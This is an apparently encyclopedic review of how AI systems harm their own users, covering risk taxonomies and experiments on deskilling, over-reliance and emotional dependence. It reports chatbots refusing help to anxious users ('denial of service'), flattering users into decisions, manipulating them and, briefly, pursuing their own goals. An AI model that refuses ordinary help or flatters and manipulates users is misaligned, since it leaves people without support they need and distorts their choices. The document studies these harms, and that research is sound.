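# AI harms experienced by users: skill erosion, emotional over-reliance, manipulation and loss of agency in sociotechnical risk frameworks

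## What does it mean to treat people as experiencers of AI outputs?

Generative AI systems can harm the people who use them as well as outsiders. A pupil who has a chatbot write every essay may never learn to write one. A person who confides in a companion app every night may drift away from friends, and someone who asks for advice may receive flattery and act on it. Researchers describe these effects with terms such as deskilling, emotional dependence, manipulation and loss of agency. In each case, the harm results from a person reading, hearing or acting on what the system produces.

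"Experiencer" is a convenient label for a person in this position, not an established term. Published frameworks refer instead to users, stakeholders or "AI subjects". The label is useful because much work on AI risk starts from what a system can do or how a criminal might use it, which makes it easy to miss harms that require neither a dangerous capability nor a criminal.

The concern is about as old as the chatbot. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' statements as questions. The method was crude, yet users reported feeling understood. Automation researchers later developed terms for how people work with machines. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces these terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who treated relying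 on automation too much ("misuse") and too little ("disuse") as opposite failures.

Those who build language technology were slower to consider ordinary users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that they mostly tested technical components in isolation before the 1990s. The web then put their systems in front of the public, and bias and interpretability became research topics. Replika, a companion chatbot, appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. More than a billion people now use AI. Earlier automation usually advised on one narrow task with a checkable answer, whereas a chatbot will help the same person with a tax form, a diagnosis and a break-up.

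### The student and the companion

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety evaluation, but the conversations gradually change how the student makes decisions and where the student turns for comfort, and the student ends up worse off.

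On one of those evenings, the student might complain about a roommate, and the companion might respond with warmth and agreement. A reviewer would find no insult, dangerous instruction or false statement in the reply. After sixty similar evenings, the student might have stopped raising problems with the roommate at all, but no reviewer could identify a single reply that caused the change.

Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "interaction harms" for such effects, meaning gradual changes in behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated exchanges. They describe how small influences can compound, as when slightly biased answers shape a long run of hiring decisions, and how empathetic replies can foster an attachment that no single reply would create. They also note that some model behaviours, such as expressing humanlike desires, may appear only after several turns. A longer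 test conversation will expose behaviour that appears late, but with compounding and attachment there may be no faulty output to find, however long the transcript.

### Other people whom AI harms

The student is easy to confuse with other people in discussions of AI risk. An attacker uses a system to hurt somebody else. The attacker's victim may never have used the system. For example, a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic deepfake is harmed by what other people make and see. A data subject is someone whose personal information a company collects or processes, and the harm is to their privacy. A displaced worker loses a job because an employer has automated it, and may never have interacted with the software.

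*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. About a fifth of the scenarios concerned the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, mostly where an AI agent supported a worker rather than replaced one. These are anticipated harms, so the share does not measure how often skills fade, but it indicates that deskilling affects workers who keep their jobs, a different group from those who are displaced.

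One person can hold several of these roles, so the roles are better for classifying harms than for classifying people. The student becomes a data subject once the companion's provider stores the conversations. A parent who sends money after hearing a cloned voice is both an attacker's victim and an experiencer, since the fraud depended on the parent believing what they heard. A biased recommendation distorts the judgement of a manager who trusts it, while the rejected applicant suffers most of the harm.

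Existing terms are often broader than "experiencer". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI subject" for any person, group, organisation or other entity affected by the use of an AI system. Two of its cases date from November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. In the other, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed how its search engine ranks pages. The student and the outlets are all AI subjects, but only the student was harmed by reading an output.

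Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents and found that most harmed people or institutions that had not interacted with the system. Malicious use, often involving deepfakes, was the most common cause. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most of the harm fell on the individual using the system.

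We can't learn much about the student from either count, because the databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one of them specifies a "sudden" event. A harm that builds up over months has no single date to report. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that slow harms, such as weaker critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, may fall largely on end users. The absence of such cases from the databases is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

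### Harm, risk and "sociotechnical"

Li and colleagues define harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", while Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, describe "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when someone's skills have faded, or their beliefs have shifted under flattery, because that person may still feel well. The interests definition already counts this as harm, but it is less clear that the lived-experience definition does, at least until something goes wrong. Work on users needs the interests definition, though somebody then has to say what a person's interests are when the person reports being content.

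Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity", so both a mild harm that is very likely and a terrible harm that is very unlikely count as risks. The definition gives no way to weigh one against the other, which is part of why people disagree about how much the word "safety" should cover.

A sociotechnical harm is one that a technology and the people around it produce together, so inspecting the technology alone will not reveal it. In the student's case, the causes might include a model that tends to agree, a business that profits from frequent use, and a first term away from home. Shelby and colleagues conclude that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms. Even so, a less agreeable model might well have helped the student.

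### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

If harm depends on people and circumstances as well as on software, tests have to cover all three. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), sets out a framework for such tests, which later researchers have widely adopted. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that developed because people were dissatisfied with checking parts one at a time. A system can fail even when every component works as intended, especially where people and software interact freely.

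The framework has three layers, and each adds context:

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Example: misinformation | The student's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts, including training data and outputs | How often does the model state falsehoods? | Does any reply contain harmful content? |
| Human interaction | People using the system, and the effects on them | Do readers believe the falsehoods? | Does the student change over months of use? |
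| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Does trust in shared media decline? | Do friendships weaken across a campus? |

Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, since they are neither stages nor a ranking, and Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between them as gradual. Besides harm to users, the human interaction layer covers usability, differences between groups of users, and how easily someone can use a system for malicious ends.

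A medical trial shows how far results at the capability layer can diverge from results with real users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge.

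Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Models' scores on exam-style questions did little to predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below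 20%.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing details, but a higher exam score would not show that they are. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the problem to a "preformulation gap". Benchmarks use cases that someone has already described clearly, whereas a worried person at home first has to work out how to describe what is wrong.

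Studies of this kind were scarce when Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023. Most existing safety evaluations were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The International AI Safety Report published in early 2026, which Computer Weekly quotes, warns of an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

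Some incidents arise outside the layers where testing is concentrated. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 1,894 incidents involving US-listed companies by the layer at which the harm arose, placing 1,107 at the capability layer, 472 in human interaction and 315 at the systemic layer. Human interaction accounts for about a quarter of the incidents, even though the databases tend to miss harms that develop slowly.

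### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust in an AI system is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while reliance is a behaviour, such as following the system's advice, using its draft or handing over a task. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that people may claim to trust a system and then act as though they do not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes the reverse case, in which a person has little trust in a system but may have to rely on it anyway. An employee whose firm has removed the alternative is in that position. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence of whether people rely on a system.

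Reliance is fairly easy to measure when a task has a right answer. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) considers reliance adequate when a person accepts correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and failing to correct wrong advice is over-reliance. An experimenter can measure over-reliance by planting known errors and counting how many go uncorrected.

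That method doesn't work for the student, because there is no established correct answer to whether to forgive a roommate. Ibrahim and colleagues observe in their paper on overreliance that deference over life choices and ethical judgements is harder to detect and potentially more consequential. Such cases need a wider definition, in which over-reliance means depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the person's own interests justify.

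The same paper distinguishes over-reliance, which happens in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using the system in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur alone. A lawyer who files a brief containing cases the system invented has over-relied on it, perhaps only once. The student might lose the habit of deciding even if all the advice they receive is sound.

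### What can show that AI caused the harm

Suppose a survey finds that the students who talk most to AI companions are also the loneliest. The companions may have made them lonely, but lonely students may equally have sought out companions, or a bereavement may have led to both. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured. Conversation logs have the same weakness, although they capture real behaviour on a larger scale than any laboratory can.

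A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning participants at random to use the system or not. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in loneliness, bereavement and everything else, measured or not. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment is the likely cause.

Because Bean and colleagues randomised participants, they can conclude that assigning people to one of those models, instead of their usual methods, made them less likely to name a relevant condition. Their explanation for this is more tentative because it rests on reading transcripts. The participants were also responding to invented illnesses, not their own.

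Trials are even more limited for studying slow harms. Few researchers could ethically assign students to months of a relationship with an AI that they expected to be damaging, so trials tend to be short or involve mild exposure. They also report average effects, which can be near zero even when a small minority of users are seriously harmed.

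## How do the main frameworks classify harms to users?

Researchers have published dozens of classifications of AI risk, and the same bad experience with a chatbot can be classified as misinformation in one, as over-reliance in another, and not appear in a third. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, but most of it arises because the frameworks group harms by different principles. Some group them by subject, others by cause or scale, and a few derive their categories from what users or journalists have reported.

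How a framework classifies harms matters because organisations use these lists, and a reviewer working from one can easily overlook a harm that has no heading. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) recommends its list as a checklist for design reviews and as a structure for audits.

### Sorting by subject

Two years before their three-layer framework for testing, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind set out the harms of language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). A conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), which has Kasirzadeh among its authors, identifies 21 risks in six areas:

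- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

The fifth area covered harms that come from talking to a machine. *Toxic Dominant Culture Maintains Norms of Oppression*, a textbook page from Ohio State Pressbooks, lists two: creating ways to exploit people's trust, and reinforcing stereotypes by suggesting that an assistant has a particular gender or ethnicity. For instance, a person might tell a friendly chatbot things they would never type into a form, or a company might give an obliging assistant a woman's name and voice.

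Much of the possible harm to users falls outside that area, however. The 2021 report puts material harm from poor medical or legal information under misinformation, along with cases where a model leads users to act unethically or illegally. It therefore places following bad legal advice in a different category from confiding too much in a humanlike assistant, which it treats as an interaction harm, although in both cases the user trusted a chatbot too much.

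The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain, is a database of 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier documents. Its Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six closely match the six areas above, and the seventh covers failures of AI systems themselves, including cases where a system pursues its own goals.

Human-computer interaction has two subdomains. One, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who treat AI systems as human, trust them or rely on them, and become emotionally or materially dependent on them or form inappropriate relationships with them or expectations of them. It also includes malicious actors who exploit that trust to collect information or manipulate people, and harm from using AI inappropriately in a critical situation such as a medical emergency. Slattery and colleagues add that over-reliance can compromise autonomy and weaken social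 ties.

The other subdomain, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", applies when people delegate key decisions to AI systems, or when AI systems make decisions that reduce human control. People may then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

Both descriptions mix causes, such as delegating a decision, with effects, such as feeling disempowered, even though a person can experience either without the other. The two subdomains also overlap, since over-reliance that compromises autonomy fits both. Deskilling is closest to enfeeblement, so it belongs under agency, and a reader who looks under over-reliance might miss it.

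Manipulation is even more scattered. It falls under malicious actors when a scammer uses AI to target someone, under system safety when a model has dangerous persuasive abilities or uses them to pursue its own goals, and under over-reliance when someone exploits a user's trust. A researcher would have to search at least three domains to find every manipulation risk in the database.

Slattery and colleagues accept such overlaps and say the domains are not mutually exclusive. They have not yet tested whether other people would place a new risk in the same subdomain as they would. The repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, which experts have tried to estimate in separate rankings. Omissions are common in the earlier frameworks, which on average mention only eight of the taxonomy's 24 subdomains.

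### Sorting by cause

The repository also has a Causal Taxonomy, which gives each risk exactly one value for entity, intent and timing. The entity is a human, an AI system or "other". A risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Timing separates risks that occur before deployment from those that occur after it. Intent and timing also have an "other" option.

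Slattery and colleagues found enough detail to code 1,480 risks this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They coded the remaining 20% as "other", which includes risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI and risks whose cause was unclear in the original document.

This scheme handles interaction harms poorly. The student who talks to a companion every evening is harmed because the companion agrees too readily and the student keeps coming back, and neither might have done the damage alone. The accurate code for the entity is therefore "other", which also covers risks that nobody could attribute. Intent is also hard to code, because a company that tunes a companion to keep people talking expects longer conversations but may not expect loneliness, at least until it sees this in its own data. Timing does little to distinguish harms to users, because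 almost all of them happen after release.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI simplifies how such harms arise. They also note that the frameworks they reviewed rarely offered a theory of how the two interact, so a better coding scheme would have had little material to code.

### Sorting by scale

Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, combine cause with scale. A "thought partner" is an AI system that reasons through a problem with someone, as when a doctor talks over a diagnosis with it, instead of carrying out a narrow task. Their framework is called RISc, for real-time, individual and societal risks from collaborative cognition. At each of the three levels they consider whether the system performs appropriately and whether people use it appropriately, which gives six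 categories:

| Level | Performance of the system | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time (a particular interaction) | Generic deliberation: a doctor's system dwells on diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Credit assignment: after a misdiagnosis, it is unclear whether the doctor or the system is responsible |
| Individual (extended use) | User manipulation: a system nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer | Cognitive atrophy: a doctor who always relies on the system gets worse at forming hypotheses |
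| Societal (wide deployment) | Systemic fragility: an outage disrupts central banks that depend on the system | Homogeneity of thought: officials who all use one model write policies that ignore local needs |

Unlike the MIT subdomains, the grid distinguishes between harm from a bad answer and gradual loss. It also allows for harm from a system that works perfectly. In the cognitive atrophy example, the doctor may receive excellent suggestions every time, and better suggestions could even make the atrophy worse by giving the doctor less reason to think.

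RISc is a proposal in a short commentary, and its examples are hypothetical. It has no category for emotional attachment because its subject is reasoning and its examples come from medicine and policy. Its treatment of manipulation is also narrow. Oktar and colleagues describe a system that somebody has programmed to manipulate its user, so it is unclear how to classify a model that flatters people without anyone having planned it.

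The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review written with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes most harms to users as systemic, alongside effects on the labour market, and covers them in a chapter on human autonomy.

Autonomy here means a capacity for self-rule, or being able to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Its two components are authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own, and not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which consists of understanding, planning and self-regulation.

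A person choosing between two jobs can lose competence, authenticity or agency separately. They have lost competence if they can no longer compare the offers without a chatbot. They have lost authenticity if they can compare the offers well but want the grander job only because a chatbot has spent weeks praising their ambition. They lack agency if they know which job they want but an automated system rejects their application unread.

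The chapter follows these distinctions only loosely. It places critical thinking and automation bias under decision-making competence, and emotional dependence and mental health under self-regulation and wellbeing. A part on information environments covers errors and sycophancy, which Bengio and colleagues treat as threats to both authenticity and competence. Manipulation has its own chapter under malicious use, even though their definition of authenticity mentions it. The report therefore separates deliberate influence from unplanned flattery, although both may affect the user in the same way.

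"Systemic" is an odd label for much of this material. Most of the studies in the chapter measure individuals, and Bengio and colleagues describe the idea that individual losses could add up to wider social effects as highly speculative. Under the three-layer model, most of these harms would belong to the human interaction layer. They did not fit the other two groups, however, because a companion app can make someone dependent without a criminal being involved and while working exactly as its makers intended.

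### Starting from what users describe

All these classifications rely on experts to decide what the harms are. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed people about harms they had experienced. The participants were adults in the United States who identified as having lived experience of mental ill health and had suffered a negative psychological effect from using a conversational agent. Between July and September 2024, 283 people completed the survey. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 290 episodes, about 70% of which involved ChatGPT. More than half of the 290 episodes occurred while the person was seeking advice.

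The researchers coded each episode for what the AI did, what effect it had and what circumstances surrounded it. Seven people with lived experience, all of whom had represented mental health communities, then discussed the results in three one-hour workshops. The taxonomy has three parts:

- **19 AI behaviours** in four groups: harmful or inappropriate content, manipulation and psychological control, violations of trust and safety, and inappropriate delivery. "Over-accommodation", or excessive agreement and flattery, is in the second group.
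- **21 psychological impacts** in six groups, which range from relations with AI and with other people to emotions, mental health and identity. They include over-reliance, emotional attachment, social withdrawal and loss of agency.
- **15 contexts** in three groups: the person's background, their psychological state, and the purpose and setting of the conversation.

Because the parts are separate, the taxonomy can describe how one behaviour affects people differently. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with fictional stories assembled from survey answers. In two of them, a chatbot gives harmful advice. John asks for help calming down after a row with his sister, and the chatbot advises him to express his anger more directly. He ignores the advice and trusts the chatbot less. Leah, who is anxious and unhappy with her body, asks how to regain control of her life, and the chatbot suggests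 restricting her diet. The suggestion encourages habits she has been fighting and, unlike the advice to John, puts her at risk of physical harm.

The reverse also happens. Jane, who is recovering from alcohol dependence, asks for ways to manage a craving, and the chatbot twice gives her the same referral to a support line. Raj, who has schizophrenia, asks about noises he keeps hearing, and the chatbot presses him to doubt his own perceptions. Jane's chatbot withheld help and Raj's was too insistent, but both people felt they had lost their individuality.

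Expert frameworks tend to miss the harm a chatbot can cause by refusing to help. Chandra and colleagues include this in their list of harmful behaviours as "denial of service". One respondent asked for help with anxiety, was told to see a doctor, and became more anxious. A developer who treats refusal as the safe default would not find this problem by checking for dangerous content. The list also includes relentless cheerfulness, which left one respondent feeling that a chatbot had dismissed their worry about a friendship.

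The method is much better at capturing upsetting moments than slow changes. In 83% of the episodes the effect began immediately, and in only 14% after some time. This pattern may reflect memory more than the effects of AI, since people can report only the changes they notice. About half of the episodes interfered with daily activities, and some effects lasted for months. But because every participant had already had a bad experience, the survey cannot show how common such experiences are.

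Because the taxonomy relies on self-report, it also classifies as negative some effects that may be good for the person. A respondent who had argued with their mother was advised by a chatbot to move out or call the police, and concluded that people should not trust advice from AI. The taxonomy records this as "erosion of trust", though the lesson seems sensible. The taxonomy also mixes some categories. Over-reliance is one of the impacts, but Chandra and colleagues also mention it when they describe personal autonomy as a context that shapes other impacts.

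### Incident reports and forum posts

Two other studies also build their categories from cases, but they draw on very different material. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents from public databases. They started with a combined list of harms from two earlier taxonomies and revised it as they read. The final version has 41 harms in 12 categories, and a separate list of 14 "failure modes", such as hallucination and malicious use, explains how the harms came about. For example, a lawyer who files court cases invented by an AI can be listed under harm to legal rights and also under two failure modes, a false output and a user who did not check it.

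For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), Zhu, Coifman and Jin collected 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 in the Reddit communities r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They used language models to identify 14 themes and assign each post to one main theme, then grouped the themes into five dimensions of experience.

The two studies differ sharply in how often they record dependence. Li and colleagues recorded over-reliance and addiction once each. In the Reddit study, "addiction, dependency and relational displacement" is the largest theme, with 176 posts. It belongs to the largest dimension, "self-regulation difficulties", which makes up about 39% of the total.

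Neither figure is a rate. The incident data miss habits that build up slowly, and they may also undercount harms to users because Li and colleagues recorded at most two harms per incident. When an incident caused more than two, they kept the most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected. If an incident harmed one user and two larger groups, the harm to the user could be left out.

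The forum data are skewed in the opposite direction, since people join a community called ChatbotAddiction because they think they have a problem. Nearly half of the posts under self-regulation difficulties concern recovery or coping, so they describe people's responses to the harm as well as the harm itself. The theme counts add up to 1,185, so the percentages describe fewer than half of the posts that Zhu and colleagues collected.

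Even so, the forum posts describe experiences that an incident database would probably miss. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot and described becoming attached to it. Others reported loss and emotional harm when an update changed how their companion behaved. These accounts cannot establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused the distress, but they are good evidence that a classification needs a category for such distress.

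"Autonomy" is particularly hard to compare across these studies because they define it differently. It is the largest category in the incident data, with 178 cases. Li and colleagues took the category from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), where autonomy includes control over one's identity and creative output. Of the 178 cases, 108 are impersonation or identity theft and 69 are losses of copyright and similar rights. Only one is a loss of autonomy or agency in the sense that the International AI Safety Report uses, so the total is little evidence that AI is weakening people's control over their lives.

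Autonomy has yet another meaning among Reddit users. Of the 166 posts in the dimension that Zhu and colleagues call "autonomy and sense of control", 146 are about misaligned AI or human extinction, and the other 20 are about privacy. Pooling the three sources under "autonomy" would combine deepfakes, fear of extinction and the decline of critical thinking.

### One decision, eight classifications

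An example helps show how the frameworks differ. Suppose a woman who has been unhappy with her partner for months describes their arguments to a chatbot and asks it to decide whether she should leave. The chatbot has heard only her side. It agrees that her partner has treated her badly and confidently tells her to leave, which she does the next day.

None of the researchers classified this case, so the placements below apply their published definitions to it:

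| Classification | Where the case could go | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Six risk areas (2021–22) | Human-computer interaction, if the chatbot exploited her trust; misinformation, if its advice was poor | Somebody has to judge the advice |
| MIT domains | Loss of agency and autonomy, because she delegated a key decision; also over-reliance | One act fits both subdomains |
| MIT causes | Human, AI or "other"; probably unintentional; after deployment | She asked and the chatbot answered, so neither is the sole cause |
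| RISc | Generic deliberation, if the advice ignored her circumstances; credit assignment, because responsibility is unclear | No category for grief or a lost relationship |
| International AI Safety Report | Human autonomy: competence, if she stopped deliberating; authenticity, if flattery changed what she wanted | One couple's separation is not systemic |
| Psychological taxonomy | Over-accommodation and over-confidence, leading to loss of agency or friction in relationships, in the context of seeking personal advice | No impact to record unless she reports a bad effect |
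| 499-incident taxonomy | Over-reliance, or loss of autonomy or agency | Absent unless somebody reports it publicly |
| Reddit themes | Addiction, dependency and relational displacement | Absent unless she posts about it, and one conversation is not an addiction |

Similar cases have been reported. A respondent in Chandra and colleagues' study, vulnerable after a breakup, said that an AI had reinforced misconceptions about relationships and caused friction with other people. Li and colleagues' data include a chatbot that convinced its user to have a dog put down. The researchers could not tell whether the decision was wrong, so they coded it as wrong. This rule was a practical way to complete a dataset, but it assumes that the user made the wrong decision, which is the hardest thing to establish about personal advice.

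Suppose the woman's partner was violent and leaving was the right decision. The misinformation label no longer applies, and she may have no negative impact to report in a survey. The MIT subdomain on agency still fits, because she handed over a key decision whatever the outcome. The classifications therefore differ on whether letting a chatbot decide is harmful in itself or only when the decision turns out badly. A person could reasonably hold either view. Someone in danger may care far more about getting out than about who made the decision. But a person who leaves a good relationship because a chatbot said to has lost something, even if they never regret it.

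If the chatbot had declined to answer, most of these frameworks would have no obvious category for the refusal, though the psychological taxonomy might list denial of service and a feeling of being unsupported. If the woman began to bring every dilemma to the chatbot, RISc's category of cognitive atrophy would become relevant, but a single evening gives no grounds for applying it.

Her partner is hard to place in any version. The partner lost a relationship after a conversation that they took no part in and could not correct. The psychological taxonomy records effects on the user, so the partner appears only as part of the friction in her relationships. Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage to "third-parties". Read literally, that would include the partner and exclude the woman, though their categories clearly cover users as well.

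Whether the decision was really hers may be the most important fact about the case, and only the idea of authenticity comes close to capturing it. Two narrower frameworks cover parts of the problem. One, on situational disempowerment, covers whether a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions remain their own. The other classifies the emotional over-reliance that could follow if she turned to the chatbot for comfort after leaving.

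## Does relying on AI erode people's skills?

Skill loss is one of the easier harms to study by experiment, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can still do. Several groups have done this with fractions, computer code and colonoscopies. People who use AI to get answers often do worse on their own soon afterwards. There is much less evidence that AI destroys skills people already have.

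### From offloading to lost practice

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a search engine. To work out 5/6 − 1/3 by hand, a pupil must find a common denominator, convert one of the fractions and subtract. A pupil who types the question into a chatbot gets the answer with almost no effort but misses the practice those steps provide. After fifty such problems, the pupil may have every answer right and be no better at fractions. This may go unnoticed until an exam, when the chatbot is unavailable.

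Relying on AI need not erode skills. The pupil might learn from the chatbot's working, or spend the saved time on harder problems. An adult who mastered fractions years ago may lose little skill in a few months without practice.

People use "deskilling" loosely for several effects that need different tests:

| Effect | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance without the tool | Someone who has just been using AI does badly when it is gone | Remove the AI and compare them with people who never had it |
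| Loss of an existing skill | Someone who could do a task well becomes worse at it | Measure the same people unaided before and after a long period of use |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A beginner completes tasks but never learns how | Have beginners work with or without AI, then test everyone unaided |
| Automation bias | Someone accepts an output that is wrong | Plant errors in the output and count how many people catch |

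Automation bias is easily confused with deskilling, but it occurs while the AI is running and can affect an expert whose skills are intact. A doctor could accept a wrong suggestion on the first day of using a system, before any skill had time to fade. Automation bias may also cause deskilling, as *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about AI in colonoscopy, suggests.

### When the AI is taken away

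Two studies from 2025 come up often in discussions of AI and thinking. Gerlich (2025) surveyed people and found that frequent AI users tended to offload more of their thinking and to show weaker critical thinking. This is a correlation, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. The survey also depended on people describing their own habits accurately. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, studied essay writing and warned of a build-up of "cognitive debt", but its sample was small, so a chance difference between groups could look like an effect of AI.

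*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three larger randomised experiments, conducted online. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States and analysed results from 1,058 of them. In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After the 12th problem, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

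The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US university admissions test. The results on the final three questions were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
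| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in solving have effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that threshold by copying the AI's answers. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, which left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available, and the effect fell by more than half. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems was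 also no longer statistically significant, so only two of the three experiments support the finding that AI makes people give up more easily.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who ignored the assistant solved 89%. These groups had scored similarly on a three-question test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have differed in ways that such a short test would miss.

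The control group had just practised on eleven or twelve problems without help, so much of the gap may be improvement that the AI users missed. The results therefore do not prove that people lost a skill in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, and do not know whether the difference would last until the next day. They suggest two reasons why AI users might give up sooner, though the experiments tested neither. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, making unaided work feel harder. People who never struggle alone may also not discover what they are capable of.

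### Failing to learn something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers doing tasks closer to ordinary work. All of them wrote Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

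The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a fairly large effect (d = 0.74). Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company which supported the research through its fellowship programme, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

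Programmers with AI probably learned less because they ran into fewer errors. In screen recordings, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works, for example when a program started an operation and failed to wait for it. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, so spending more time typing did not help by itself.

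Four people left all the coding to the assistant. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code, and they were the slowest and scored lowest, averaging 24%. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Only two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they had the highest average, 86%. As in the fractions experiments, people chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions.

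The study lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as they could. They received a flat fee and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. An employee who will use a library for months has many more chances to learn it, but also to let the AI do the work.

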